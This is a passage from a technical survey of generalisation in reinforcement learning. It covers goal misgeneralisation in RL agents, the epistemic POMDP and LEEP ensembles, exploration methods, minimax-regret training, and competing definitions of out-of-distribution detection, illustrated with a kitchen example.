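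They attribute this to how a computer stores colour. Each image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on green will later treat a green line as its target and overlook a red one. In tests on a black background, agents split roughly evenly between red and green lines. That preference accounted for about half of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), and the rest remains unexplained.

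The agents in each comparison differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the selection of training levels. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that a claim about what an agent has learned may hold for one training run but not the next. Langosco and colleagues had reported consistent behaviour across several seeds, but so few runs would probably miss an exception that occurs once in 500.

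Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such preferences follow any pattern. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a given colour and shape in small mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then offered each agent every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. For each agent, they gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

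P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If an agent's choices were erratic or ran in circles, no set of scores would fit them. The fitted scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of pairs left out of the fitting, so the preferences were largely coherent, although training had never offered the agents a choice between two goals.

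Shape influenced these agents more than colour did, the opposite of the yellow gem result. The two studies used different objects and mazes, and if the colour-channel explanation is right, neither result should be read as a general rule about agents. Brown and Young also found that agents trained to pursue one object and then another continued to value the features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and the new feature less. An agent trained on a red cross and then on a red ring would care less about rings than one whose first goal had nothing in common with the second. Reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change which objects the agent pursued.

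## Why high training reward does not settle what was learned

The agents in the previous section all earned high reward in training but learned different things. In supervised learning, a model that fits enough training examples usually does well on new examples from the same source. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that the same doesn't hold for RL agents, even when training and test scenarios come from the same distribution and the agent can see everything relevant.

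The paper's opening example is a robot that must find and feed the otters in each new zoo it visits. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map that unambiguously marks the right one. During training, the robot learns to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so following maps earns more reward than looking through windows. In new zoos it will misread some maps. If it misreads more than 5% of them, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

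### The epistemic POMDP

A finite set of training scenarios is compatible with more than one environment. For example, many rules for reading maps agree on all the training maps but disagree on the next one. Ghosh and colleagues express this in Bayesian terms. The agent starts with a prior distribution P(M) over possible environments M and updates it on the training data D to get a posterior P(M | D). With limited data, the posterior still covers several environments.

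At test time, the agent is in one of these environments and can't observe which. The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the problem would be fully observed for a person who knew how to read it. But the robot is unsure how to read it, so it is no better off than if part of the map were missing. A decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP because the agent's uncertainty about its environment is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data.

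Formally, each episode of the epistemic POMDP begins with a random draw of an environment M from the posterior. The state is the pair (M, s), where s is the ordinary state, and the agent observes only s. M stays fixed until the episode ends and determines the transitions and rewards. The expected test return of a policy π is then its return in this new problem,

J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D),

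where J_M(π) is the return of π in environment M.

This matters because fully observed and partially observed problems have different kinds of solution. A fully observed problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, and standard algorithms look for one. In a partially observed problem, the best policy generally uses memory, because the episode's history is evidence about the hidden part. Without memory, the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

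The conclusion depends on a sensible prior. If the prior gives no weight to the possibility that the coin in CoinRun could move, even an agent that solves the epistemic POMDP perfectly may run past the coin. The argument describes what an ideal learner would do with its uncertainty, but not how to make a neural network uncertain about the right things.

### The fridge and the cupboard

In a variant of the kitchen game, the kitchen has a cupboard as well as a fridge, and a note on the screen gives the apple's location in words the agent never saw in training. Based on its experience, the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the apple being in the fridge and 0.3 to it being in the cupboard. Each opening takes one step, and the episode ends when the agent opens the right door.

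An agent that always opens the fridge finds the apple in one step 70% of the time and never finds it the other 30%, so its average number of steps is infinite. If it had only one attempt, as in ordinary classification, always choosing the fridge would be the best policy.

Now suppose that a memoryless agent opens the fridge with probability p at every step and the cupboard otherwise. If the apple is in the fridge, let E be the expected number of steps. The agent always uses one step, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If the apple is in the cupboard, the same reasoning gives 1/(1 − p). The overall average is

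E(p) = 0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p).

The minimum is where the derivative is zero:

−0.7/p² + 0.3/(1 − p)² = 0, so p/(1 − p) = √(0.7/0.3) ≈ 1.53.

This gives p ≈ 0.60 and an average of about 1.16 + 0.76 = 1.92 steps. Ghosh and colleagues derive that, for any number of options and without discounting, the best memoryless policy chooses each option with probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being right.

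An agent that remembers its failure can open the fridge first and, if that fails, the cupboard. It needs an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 steps.

| Policy | Steps if in fridge | Steps if in cupboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fridge | 1 | never ends | infinite |
| Fridge with probability 0.99 | 1.01 | 100 | 30.7 |
| Fridge with probability 0.60 | 1.65 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Fridge, then cupboard | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |

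The exact amount of randomness matters little here. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step takes 2 steps on average to open the right door. An agent does badly when it is nearly certain of its choice, and training makes it nearly certain when it can read every training note. In those kitchens, an agent that keeps trying its first choice and an agent that switches after a failure both open the right door on the first try. They earn the same training return, so training does not favour the agent that switches.

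Ghosh and colleagues ran an experiment with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent had to keep guessing a picture's category until it was right, and it lost 1 point for each wrong guess. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action, on 10,000 pictures. When the DQN agent's first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess at every later step. They compared it with an agent that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked through the categories from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, but the DQN agent did worst on new pictures.

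### Why extra randomness is not enough

Many algorithms reward agents for being unpredictable, which would stop an agent from opening the fridge over and over. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that rewarding unpredictability can fail badly when the randomness doesn't depend on what the agent is uncertain about. For example, suppose an agent faces ten forks in a row, and the goal is equally likely to be behind ten left turns or ten right turns. A failed attempt returns the agent to the start. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first fork and keeps to it, so half of its attempts succeed. An agent that also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the other nine forks succeeds in only ½ × 0.9⁹, or about 19%, of its attempts. An agent that turns at random at every fork succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average.

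Picking the policy that is optimal in most of the possible environments is also unsafe. Suppose an action earns 1 point in 99% of them and loses 199 points in the rest, while doing nothing earns 0. The action averages −1, so an agent that chose at random between the two would do better, at −0.5.

Another of their constructions has two equally likely environments. Action A earns 1 in one and loses 2 in the other, action B does the reverse, and action C always earns 0. A memoryless agent should choose C, even though C isn't the best action in either environment. Training one specialist for each environment and mixing their actions would never produce C. An agent with memory that could see its rewards would do better to try A once to find out which environment it was in.

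### Linked ensembles

In most realistic problems, nobody can compute the posterior over environments. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble, a group of separately initialised policies, in a method called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP):

1. Draw several sets of levels at random, with replacement, from the training levels. The sets overlap but differ, and each stands in for one environment that the agent might face.
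2. Create a separate policy network for each set.
3. Let each policy play the levels in its own set and update it with PPO, adding a penalty for disagreement with the combined policy.
4. Form the combined policy by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any member assigns to it, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Steps 3 and 4 alternate throughout training, and the combined policy is the one that acts at test time. Each member minimises

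L(πᵢ) = L_PPO(πᵢ) + λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ π),

where π is the combined policy, λ sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose three members open the fridge with probability 0.95 and a fourth opens the cupboard with probability 0.95. The highest probability for each action is 0.95, so the combined policy opens each door with probability 0.5. Averaging the members' probabilities would instead give the fridge about 0.73. Taking the maximum keeps any action that at least one member favours, which protects the agent from discarding the right one. However, the combined policy has no memory, so in this kitchen it could at best approach 1.92 steps and could not reach 1.3.

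Ghosh and colleagues prove that a version of this objective recovers the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments if the penalty weight is large enough. With four policies, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula requires a weight of more than 3,500. They used a weight of 1, chosen by trial on one game, and a slightly different form of the penalty. The proof therefore motivates the method, but the evidence for LEEP in practice comes from experiments.

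A 2021 study tested LEEP with four policies on four Procgen games with large generalisation gaps, training on 200 levels and averaging over five seeds. LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO, with less variation between seeds. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO got worse on new levels during training and ended below its random starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty scored higher than PPO in Maze but lower than LEEP. A version that averaged the ensemble's members also scored lower than LEEP.

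These results support the idea that an agent should hedge when it is unsure, but four resampled sets give only a crude estimate of that uncertainty, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. Resampling also can't represent one kind of uncertainty. If the coin is at the right-hand end of all 200 levels, it is there in every resampled set too, and all four policies may learn to run to the right.

### More varied scenarios

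The obvious remedy is to train on more varied scenarios, which rules out more of the possible environments. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a simulated robot arm that has to reach a fixed point. The arm's shoulder is at a different position on a circle around that point in each training scenario, and it can be anywhere on the circle during testing. The researchers used policy distillation, in which a new network learns to copy the actions of an already trained agent.

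| Shoulder positions in training | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

Training return is practically the same in all three rows and says nothing about the nearly threefold difference in test return.

The accompanying theorem bounds the shortfall in test return by a constant times

κC₁ + C₂/√N,

where N is the number of distilled networks whose outputs are averaged, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and κ measures how far a test scenario can lie from the nearest training scenario. For rotations in a plane, κ is about 1.41 with two evenly spaced positions, 0.77 with four and 0.39 with eight. Adding networks shrinks only the second term, so even an unlimited ensemble can't make up for missing scenarios. In the experiment with four positions, increasing the ensemble from 1 to 10 to 100 networks raised the test return from 0.78 to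 0.86 to 0.98. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, smooth dynamics and a teacher that is optimal in training, none of which holds exactly in practice.

Unlike in LEEP, all the networks in these ensembles copy the same teacher on the same data, so their disagreements come from their random initial weights and don't represent different possible environments. Averaging removes some of this random variation.

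When new scenarios are hard to obtain, a designer can try to synthesise them. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses a linear approximation around a training context to estimate how transitions and rewards would change if the context shifted slightly, then generates artificial experience for nearby contexts. This suits quantities such as mass or friction in deterministic control problems. It doesn't help with the move from fridge to cupboard, because a small shift in context can't turn one into the other.

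Training variety also has a theoretical limit. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 proof that for some families of contextual decision problems, no method can find the optimal policy for each member without experience of that member. In the example of the two kitchens with an unreadable note, the optimal policy opens the fridge first in one kitchen and the cupboard first in the other, so no single policy is optimal in both.

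### Exploration beyond the rewarded path

An agent can also get more variety from its existing training scenarios by exploring them more widely. As training proceeds, it increasingly visits only the states along its preferred route, which can create misleading correlations that don't hold across the whole environment. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) proposed that exploring also gathers knowledge that helps in unseen environments. Their method, EDE, uses an ensemble to estimate epistemic uncertainty and steers the agent towards states where that uncertainty is high. Some detectors also use ensemble disagreement to estimate uncertainty. EDE was the first value-based method to reach the best published results on both Procgen and Crafter, a survival game.

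*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen. An agent starts at one of the four tips of a cross-shaped grid and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training scenarios has its own starting tip and background colour, so the colour perfectly predicts the correct move on the optimal paths. A PPO agent solved all four training scenarios but failed when the background was white. If the agent also visits the other tips in each scenario, it sees every colour paired with every correct move, and the correlation disappears. Agents trained this way did much better on the white background, although they had never seen it either.

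The extra states help only if the agent learns the right thing about them. A value-based agent estimates an action's return partly from its own estimate for the next state. These estimates are poor in rarely visited states. Weltevrede and colleagues added a few random transitions to the training data of a DQN agent in Four Rooms, a grid world with movable doorways and goals. Test performance rose slightly, but the average error in the agent's value estimates also rose.

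Weltevrede and colleagues' remedy, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of steps in which a separate policy explores and ignores reward. The agent takes over wherever that policy stops and learns only from the steps after that, so it practises solving the task from many unusual positions. In Four Rooms, with 200 training scenarios and 200 test scenarios that the agent could not reach during training, Explore-Go improved the test performance of both DQN and PPO, even though PPO's training performance was lower with Explore-Go. Weltevrede and colleagues also tested an agent that uses a component of EDE to keep exploring throughout training. This agent covered more of the possible states and actions, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on the test scenarios.

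This comparison suggests that accurate values matter as well as coverage, though Weltevrede and colleagues say it doesn't fully separate their effects. Most of their tasks also consist of reaching a particular state. The benefit did extend to a first-person maze in ViZDoom, where the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

The distillation study later combined exploration with ensembles. Its teacher, a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go in Four Rooms, scored 0.92 in training and 0.74 on the test. The average of ten networks that copied this teacher from a wide range of starting positions did significantly better on the test. This approach required about 12% more interaction with the environment.

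Exploration can break correlations that come from the agent's own route, but not those the designer built into every scenario, such as the coin's position in CoinRun.

### Selecting scenarios by regret

Breaking such a correlation requires scenarios in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy lead to different behavior. The training set may contain such scenarios, but too few to affect the agent much. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels helped, but a designer would only think to do this if they suspected the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies whether a training method can find these levels automatically.

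Let V(π; θ) be the average return of policy π in level θ. The usual expected-value objective is to

maximise E[ V(π; θ) ], with θ drawn from a fixed training distribution.

The regret of a policy in a level is the difference between the best possible return there and its own,

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

The minimax-regret objective is to minimise the largest regret that an adversary could cause by choosing the levels,

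minimise over π the maximum over θ of G(π; θ).

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner averages about 0.99 points. If training stops once a policy is within 0.02 of the best average, it could stop with this policy. An adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret is 1.

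The paper's two theorems generalise this example. Let α be the proportion of training levels that distinguish the goals, β the proportion after deployment, and C the minimum loss from pursuing the proxy in such a level. Suppose training finds some policy within ε of the optimum. If α ≤ ε, then at least one policy that satisfies the expected-value objective pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than βC after deployment. Under the minimax-regret objective, every policy within ε of the optimum also comes within ε of the best return after deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This is because a policy that is optimal in every level has zero regret, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum can't lose more than ε in any level.

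The first theorem shows only that a bad policy is acceptable under the expected-value objective, not that training will find it. The second assumes that the designer can generate the distinguishing levels, that the reward is correct in them, and that the agent can observe which level it is in. Without the last assumption, the guarantee has to allow for regret that no policy can avoid. In the kitchen with the unreadable note, the lowest worst-case regret comes from tossing a coin to choose the first door and then trying the other. This takes 1.5 steps on average wherever the apple is, half a step more than if the agent knew its location. It is also 0.2 steps more on average than starting with the fridge, because minimax regret doesn't take into account that the apple is more likely to be there.

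Regret is a better target for the adversary than low reward. An adversary that minimised reward could choose unsolvable mazes, where every policy scores zero and the agent learns nothing about its goal.

The experiments used three grid worlds: one where cheese was usually in the corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. The researchers varied the proportion of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. With domain randomisation, the standard method of sampling levels from a fixed distribution, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal in the corner and key tasks, and 1% in the dish task. At lower proportions, they competently pursued the proxy goal instead.

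They compared this with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them. ACCEL also randomly edits the stored levels. When 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, both methods prevented the failure in the corner task. When they gave ACCEL the true maximum return of each level, it remained robust in all three tasks at every nonzero proportion they tried.

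In practice, the true maximum return is unknown, so the methods have to estimate it from the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return there by chance, and the methods underestimated its regret. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than plain domain randomisation.

Both methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare. Prioritised replay can't store a level that it has never sampled, and the edits in the main ACCEL experiments never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL succeeded with edits that could do so, even when the original training set contained no distinguishing levels. This is good evidence for the objective, but the designer still has to provide edits that can move the cheese out of the corner.

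### Training without the noise

Regret-based training deliberately uses a different mix of levels from the one the agent will meet. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) presents a more surprising case against training on the target environment. It compares agents trained in a noisy game with agents trained in the same game without noise, testing both in the noisy game.

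The games were simplified versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, in which a program could list every state. For each possible next state s′, Bono and colleagues added a random number δ to the transition probability and rescaled,

T_δ(s′ | s, a) = (|S| · T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′)) / (|S| + Σδ),

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all next states. The random numbers had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. This made some moves possible that the original rules forbid. Other variants changed the behaviour of PacMan's ghosts or the opposing paddle in Pong, for a total of 60 environments.

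The agents used tabular learning, which stores a separate value for each state-action pair. They trained for 1,000 episodes, and Bono and colleagues averaged the results over 500 agents. In several environments from each game, the agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than the agents trained with noise. The same happened when agents trained with randomly moving ghosts faced ghosts that could teleport.

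The agents trained with noise must have fallen short of the optimal policy for the noisy game, because otherwise the agents trained in the quiet game could not have outperformed them. A plausible reason is that noise makes it harder to estimate which actions are good, especially as Bono and colleagues drew new noise before each game. Their results weaken the assumption as practical advice when training is limited, but not as a claim about what an agent could eventually learn.

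The effect was not universal. In one PacMan layout, for example, the agents trained with noise did better. Bono and colleagues compared the state-action pairs each kind of agent had visited, and found that these differed more when training with noise did better. This difference in exploration is a plausible explanation, because a tabular agent has learned nothing about states it has never visited. The supporting correlations are modest, at 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. They are also positive, but under the paper's definitions they should be negative if greater divergence favoured training with noise, so one of the definitions or signs is probably reversed.

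The main results come from small games and tabular agents. Bono and colleagues report some DQN experiments in a supplement, but they leave open whether the results extend to deep reinforcement learning. The study gives engineers a reason to try a less noisy simulator alongside the realistic one, but not to leave out situations that the agent will have to handle.

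## What counts as out of distribution for an agent

Even a varied training set leaves some situations out, and a detector needs a definition of which ones should raise an alarm. Researchers have not agreed on one. Haider, Roscher and colleagues wrote in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023) that the field had no common understanding of the term "out of distribution", and Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues reported in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) that there was still no consensus.

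### From classifiers to agents

The term "out of distribution" comes from work on classifiers. Suppose a classifier has learned to sort photographs into cats and dogs. A blurred photograph of a cat looks unusual but still belongs to a known class, whereas a photograph of a horse belongs to neither. A 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues, which much of the reinforcement learning literature follows, calls the blurred cat a sensory anomaly and the horse a semantic anomaly. It uses "out-of-distribution detection" for finding semantic anomalies when the training data contain several classes. The classes provide a clear test, because an image is out of distribution when none of the labels is right for it.

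An agent has no such labels. As Haider and colleagues point out, many policies can be equally good, so one observation can have several right actions. In the original kitchen, an agent that has just opened the fridge can take the apple at once or needlessly enter "open fridge" again first. Without discounting, both choices earn 1 point.

The agent helps to produce its own data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) contrasts this with a classifier, whose test images usually come from an outside source. Each action affects the next state and therefore everything the agent sees later. One bad action can lead the agent into states it has never visited, even though the environment works exactly as it did in training.

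This makes the phrase "training distribution" ambiguous, because agents explore at first and later settle into a routine. Haider and colleagues fit their detector to episodes played by a fixed policy, ideally one that has finished training. In the kitchen, an agent might have taken the pear hundreds of times before it learned to prefer the apple. A detector fitted to the finished agent's episodes would flag holding the pear as new, despite the agent's experience of it.

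### Observations, transitions and stretches of behaviour

The simplest definition counts an observation o as out of distribution if it was rare in training,

p_train(o) < c,

where c is a small threshold. Prashant and colleagues use a similar idea for states. In what they call state-based out-of-distribution execution, the agent reaches a state that it met too seldom in training.

Their other category, environment-based execution, concerns transitions. The agent recognises the states and actions, but an action now has different consequences. Let T_train be the transition probabilities that the agent experienced in training and T_deploy those it faces in use. A transition from s to s′ under policy π is out of distribution if

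P( T_train(s′ | s, π(s)) ≠ T_deploy(s′ | s, π(s)) ) > δ,

where δ sets the tolerance. Since T_train reflects the agent's actual experience, this condition also covers states with too little data.

Prashant and colleagues then replace this condition with another, because they also want to flag states whose outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The replacement compares the actual next state with the one expected from training,

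P( E_train[s′] ≠ s′ ) > δ.

If the states are discrete categories, the most frequent next state replaces the expected one. Suppose the fridge door sticks at random on 40% of pulls, both in training and afterwards. A pull most often opens the door, and the actual result differs from this with probability 0.4. Since this exceeds δ = 0.3, every pull is out of distribution under the second condition, even though the door has not changed. The pulls would not be out of distribution under the first condition.

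The second condition therefore mixes unfamiliarity with chance, since an agent may be very familiar with a door whose behavior it can't predict. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of detectors for supervised models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that methods based on uncertainty wrongly equate high uncertainty with being out of distribution, and that better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't fix this.

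A case can be out of distribution under a state-based definition but not under a transition-based one, or the reverse. A spacecraft that has drifted far from its usual landing route is in an unfamiliar state, but its engines and gravity work as before, so each transition may be easy to predict. In the sticky door example, the agent knows both the closed fridge and the command "open fridge", and only the result is unexpected.

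A third definition applies to a stretch of behaviour. It takes the last W observations and actions together and asks whether that sequence was rare in training. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many real faults show up only at this level. Dust on a robot's camera lens causes the same error in one image after another, whereas most earlier benchmarks used errors that were independent from step to step. They built test scenarios in which the noise n at step t follows

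n_t = φ n_{t−1} + e_t,

where e_t is a fresh random number. Before the fault, φ is 0 and the errors are independent. Afterwards, φ can be as high as 0.95, so an error tends to persist. Nasvytis and colleagues kept the overall noise level constant, which means that a single reading reveals little and a run of readings can reveal the fault.

The designer of a detector chooses the length of the stretch. DEXTER, the detector from the same study, uses windows of ten steps, while *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) summarises an episode by its mean and its similarity to a summary of the training data.

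### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Nasvytis and colleagues also proposed terms that adapt the survey's two kinds of anomaly to agents. A sensory anomaly is an observation shift, which changes what the agent observes but not the dynamics. A semantic anomaly is a dynamics shift. Generalised out-of-distribution detection means detecting either kind.

Both can occur together, as in their example of a self-driving car that trained in normal weather and drives into a hailstorm. The ice disturbs the camera images and makes the road slippery. This example is part of their argument against the narrower definition by Haider and colleagues, which counts only semantic anomalies and leaves sensor noise to older methods.

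Haider and colleagues define an out-of-distribution sample as one that comes from a semantically altered version of the training problem. Their formula allows a change to any part of the Markov decision process, including the reward, but they argue that a semantic change should affect the transition function. They also distinguish severe changes, which they expect to lower the policy's performance and trigger the detector, from minor ones, which should not lower any policy's performance and need no alarm. The definition therefore depends on the agent. The sticky door is a severe change for the fixed script, which fails there, but a minor one for the door checker, which pulls again.

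The meaning of "semantic" has also shifted. For a classifier, a semantic anomaly is an input that calls for a new answer. The pear kitchen seems the closest counterpart, because the agent should now fetch a different fruit. But Nasvytis and colleagues wouldn't count it as a semantic anomaly, because every command there still has the same effect. Prashant and colleagues likewise assume that the reward attached to each state stays the same after training.

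Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) give the broadest definition in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They count a condition as out of distribution when any component of the loop between agent and environment differs from training. That would include a changed reward, although their experiments cover only observations, actions and transitions.

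### The four kitchens under each definition

The next table applies these definitions to an agent trained only in the original kitchen. In the row for transitions, the state consists of the door and the location of each fruit. The last row shows whether the commands that solved the original kitchen stop working.

| Definition | Apple on the table | Reworded | Sticky door | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
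| Rare observation | Yes | Yes | Only if the screen shows a new message | Yes |
| Rare or changed transition | Yes, new state | No | Yes, at the first pull | No |
| Rare stretch of text and commands | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the first pull | Yes |
| Sensory anomaly | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Semantic anomaly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Severe change in dynamics | No | No | For the fixed script only | No |
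| Any changed component | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Do the old commands stop working?* | *Yes* | *No* | *Yes* | *Yes* |

None of the definitions matches the last row. Those based on on-screen text flag the reworded kitchen, even though the old commands still work there. The semantic anomaly definition avoids this false alarm but misses two of the three kitchens that need new behaviour.

The two entries are unclear because moving the apple or changing the instruction alters what the agent sees without altering the dynamics, which fits the wording of the sensory definition. But the examples Nasvytis and colleagues give are faults, such as a camera glitch, that distort the state on its way to the agent, whereas the screen in the table kitchen is accurate. An engineer who treated the line about the apple as a sensor fault would repair the one thing that could help the agent.

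The transition definition comes closest to the last row, missing only the pear. If the state included the requested fruit, the two rows would match exactly, since the agent has never been in a kitchen where someone wanted a pear. But this works only because we chose a state that includes what is requested and not how it is worded. A detector that reads the raw text also has to separate the request from its wording, or it will treat "refrigerator" and "pear" as equally new.

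### Delayed observations

An observation can look normal on its own and still be anomalous in context. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues simulate a delayed sensor by replacing each observation after a certain step with the one from up to ten steps earlier, while leaving the record of actions unchanged. Every observation is a real one from normal operation, so a detector that scores observations one at a time can't detect the delay. The anomaly appears only when an observation is compared with its context, for example when a spacecraft fires its main engine and its recorded speed doesn't respond. Delay was among the hardest anomalies for their detectors to identify.

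In the kitchen example, if the screen lags by one command, an agent that enters "open fridge" opens the door but still sees a description of a closed fridge. It would see the same description if the door had stuck and the screen gave no special message about the failed pull.

| | Door after the first pull | Screen after the first pull | Quickest way to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed screen | Open | Closed | Take the apple |
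| Sticky door | Closed | Closed | Pull again, then take the apple |

The agent has entered the same command and read the same text in both kitchens, but the fastest next command differs. The delayed screen is a sensory anomaly and the other kitchen has a semantic anomaly, but the agent cannot yet tell them apart. A detector could correctly report that something is wrong without being able to identify the kind of fault. The fixed script succeeds with the delayed screen because it never reads the screen. The door checker succeeds in both kitchens but uses an unnecessary command when the screen lags.

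The benchmark's delay is simpler than a real one. Mittag and colleagues edit the observations after the episode is over, so the agent never acts on late information. With a real delay, the agent would also react late, and the resulting errors might lead it into unfamiliar states that are easier to detect.

A longer delay isn't always a larger anomaly. In their study of transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues measured how much each fault changed the data before testing any detector. They excluded delay from four of six environments because its measured effect fell significantly as the delay grew. Three of the four simulate walking or running bodies, and the other simulates a swinging, pendulum-like arm. The effect may fall because these movements repeat, so an observation from one full cycle earlier looks much like the current one.

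### Novelty, failure and the right action

An engineer may want a detector to tell whether a situation is new, whether the agent will fail in it, or whether it calls for a different action from the one that worked in training. The answers often coincide, so the three questions are easy to confuse, but the answers can differ in the kitchen examples. Another agent, the phrase matcher, helps show this. It opens the fridge only when it reads the exact sentence from training and otherwise enters "take apple from fridge".

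| Agent and kitchen | New? | Does the agent fail? | Different commands needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script, reworded | Yes | No | No |
| Phrase matcher, reworded | Yes | Yes | No |
| Door checker, sticky door | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent that only opens the fridge, original | No | Yes | No |

An alarm in the first and third cases would interrupt an agent that was about to succeed. In the last case, a novelty detector would raise no alarm while the agent failed.

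That last agent is artificial, but trained agents also fail without any shift in distribution. The CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels failed many new ones, although these came from the same distribution as the training levels. A detector meant to flag only changes in that distribution should not have flagged any of the new levels.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) separates novelty from failure for classifiers. It defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which the model is correct,

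D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where Ω(x) is the true answer for input x. An ideal monitor raises an alarm for every input outside this set and for no other. A second network with other weights would usually have a different scope and need a different monitor, even if both had trained on the same data.

The formula doesn't carry over directly, because an agent has no single true answer Ω(x). Regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own, could take its place. The scope of a policy π would then be the set of scenarios θ in which its regret G(π; θ) is at most some small tolerance. The fixed script's scope would include the original and reworded kitchens, and the door checker's would also include the sticky door. This definition is probably closer to what an engineer wants to know, but scope is much harder to determine at run time, because nobody knows the best possible return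 in a scenario that has just appeared.

### Missing actions in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, "out of distribution" has a separate meaning. An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset of someone else's behaviour and can't try anything out during training. An action is out of distribution if the dataset contains few or no examples of it in the given state, even if the environment hasn't changed.

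Actions missing from the training data are a problem for offline agents. The agent estimates the value of each action and prefers the one with the highest estimate, but without data, some estimates are far too high. An online agent would try the action, get a lower return than it predicted and correct the estimate. An offline agent cannot try the action, so the error remains and affects its policy. Many methods therefore lower the estimated values of all unseen actions.

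Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, object that penalising all unseen actions also discourages good ones. They use a learned model to predict where an unseen action would lead. They call the action beneficial if the predicted next state is familiar and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the state that would follow the best action in the dataset, and detrimental otherwise. Their method gives beneficial actions a bonus and penalises only detrimental ones. For example, if every player in a dataset walked the long way round a table to reach the fridge, cutting straight across would be an unseen action. It would count as beneficial because it leads to a familiar spot nearer the fridge.

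The distinction is only as reliable as the learned model and value estimates used to make it, but it gives another reason not to equate novelty with danger.

### Whether every state is new

A more basic objection is that, with enough dimensions, practically every test state is new. Under a common definition, a model interpolates only when a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that this almost never happens in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions.

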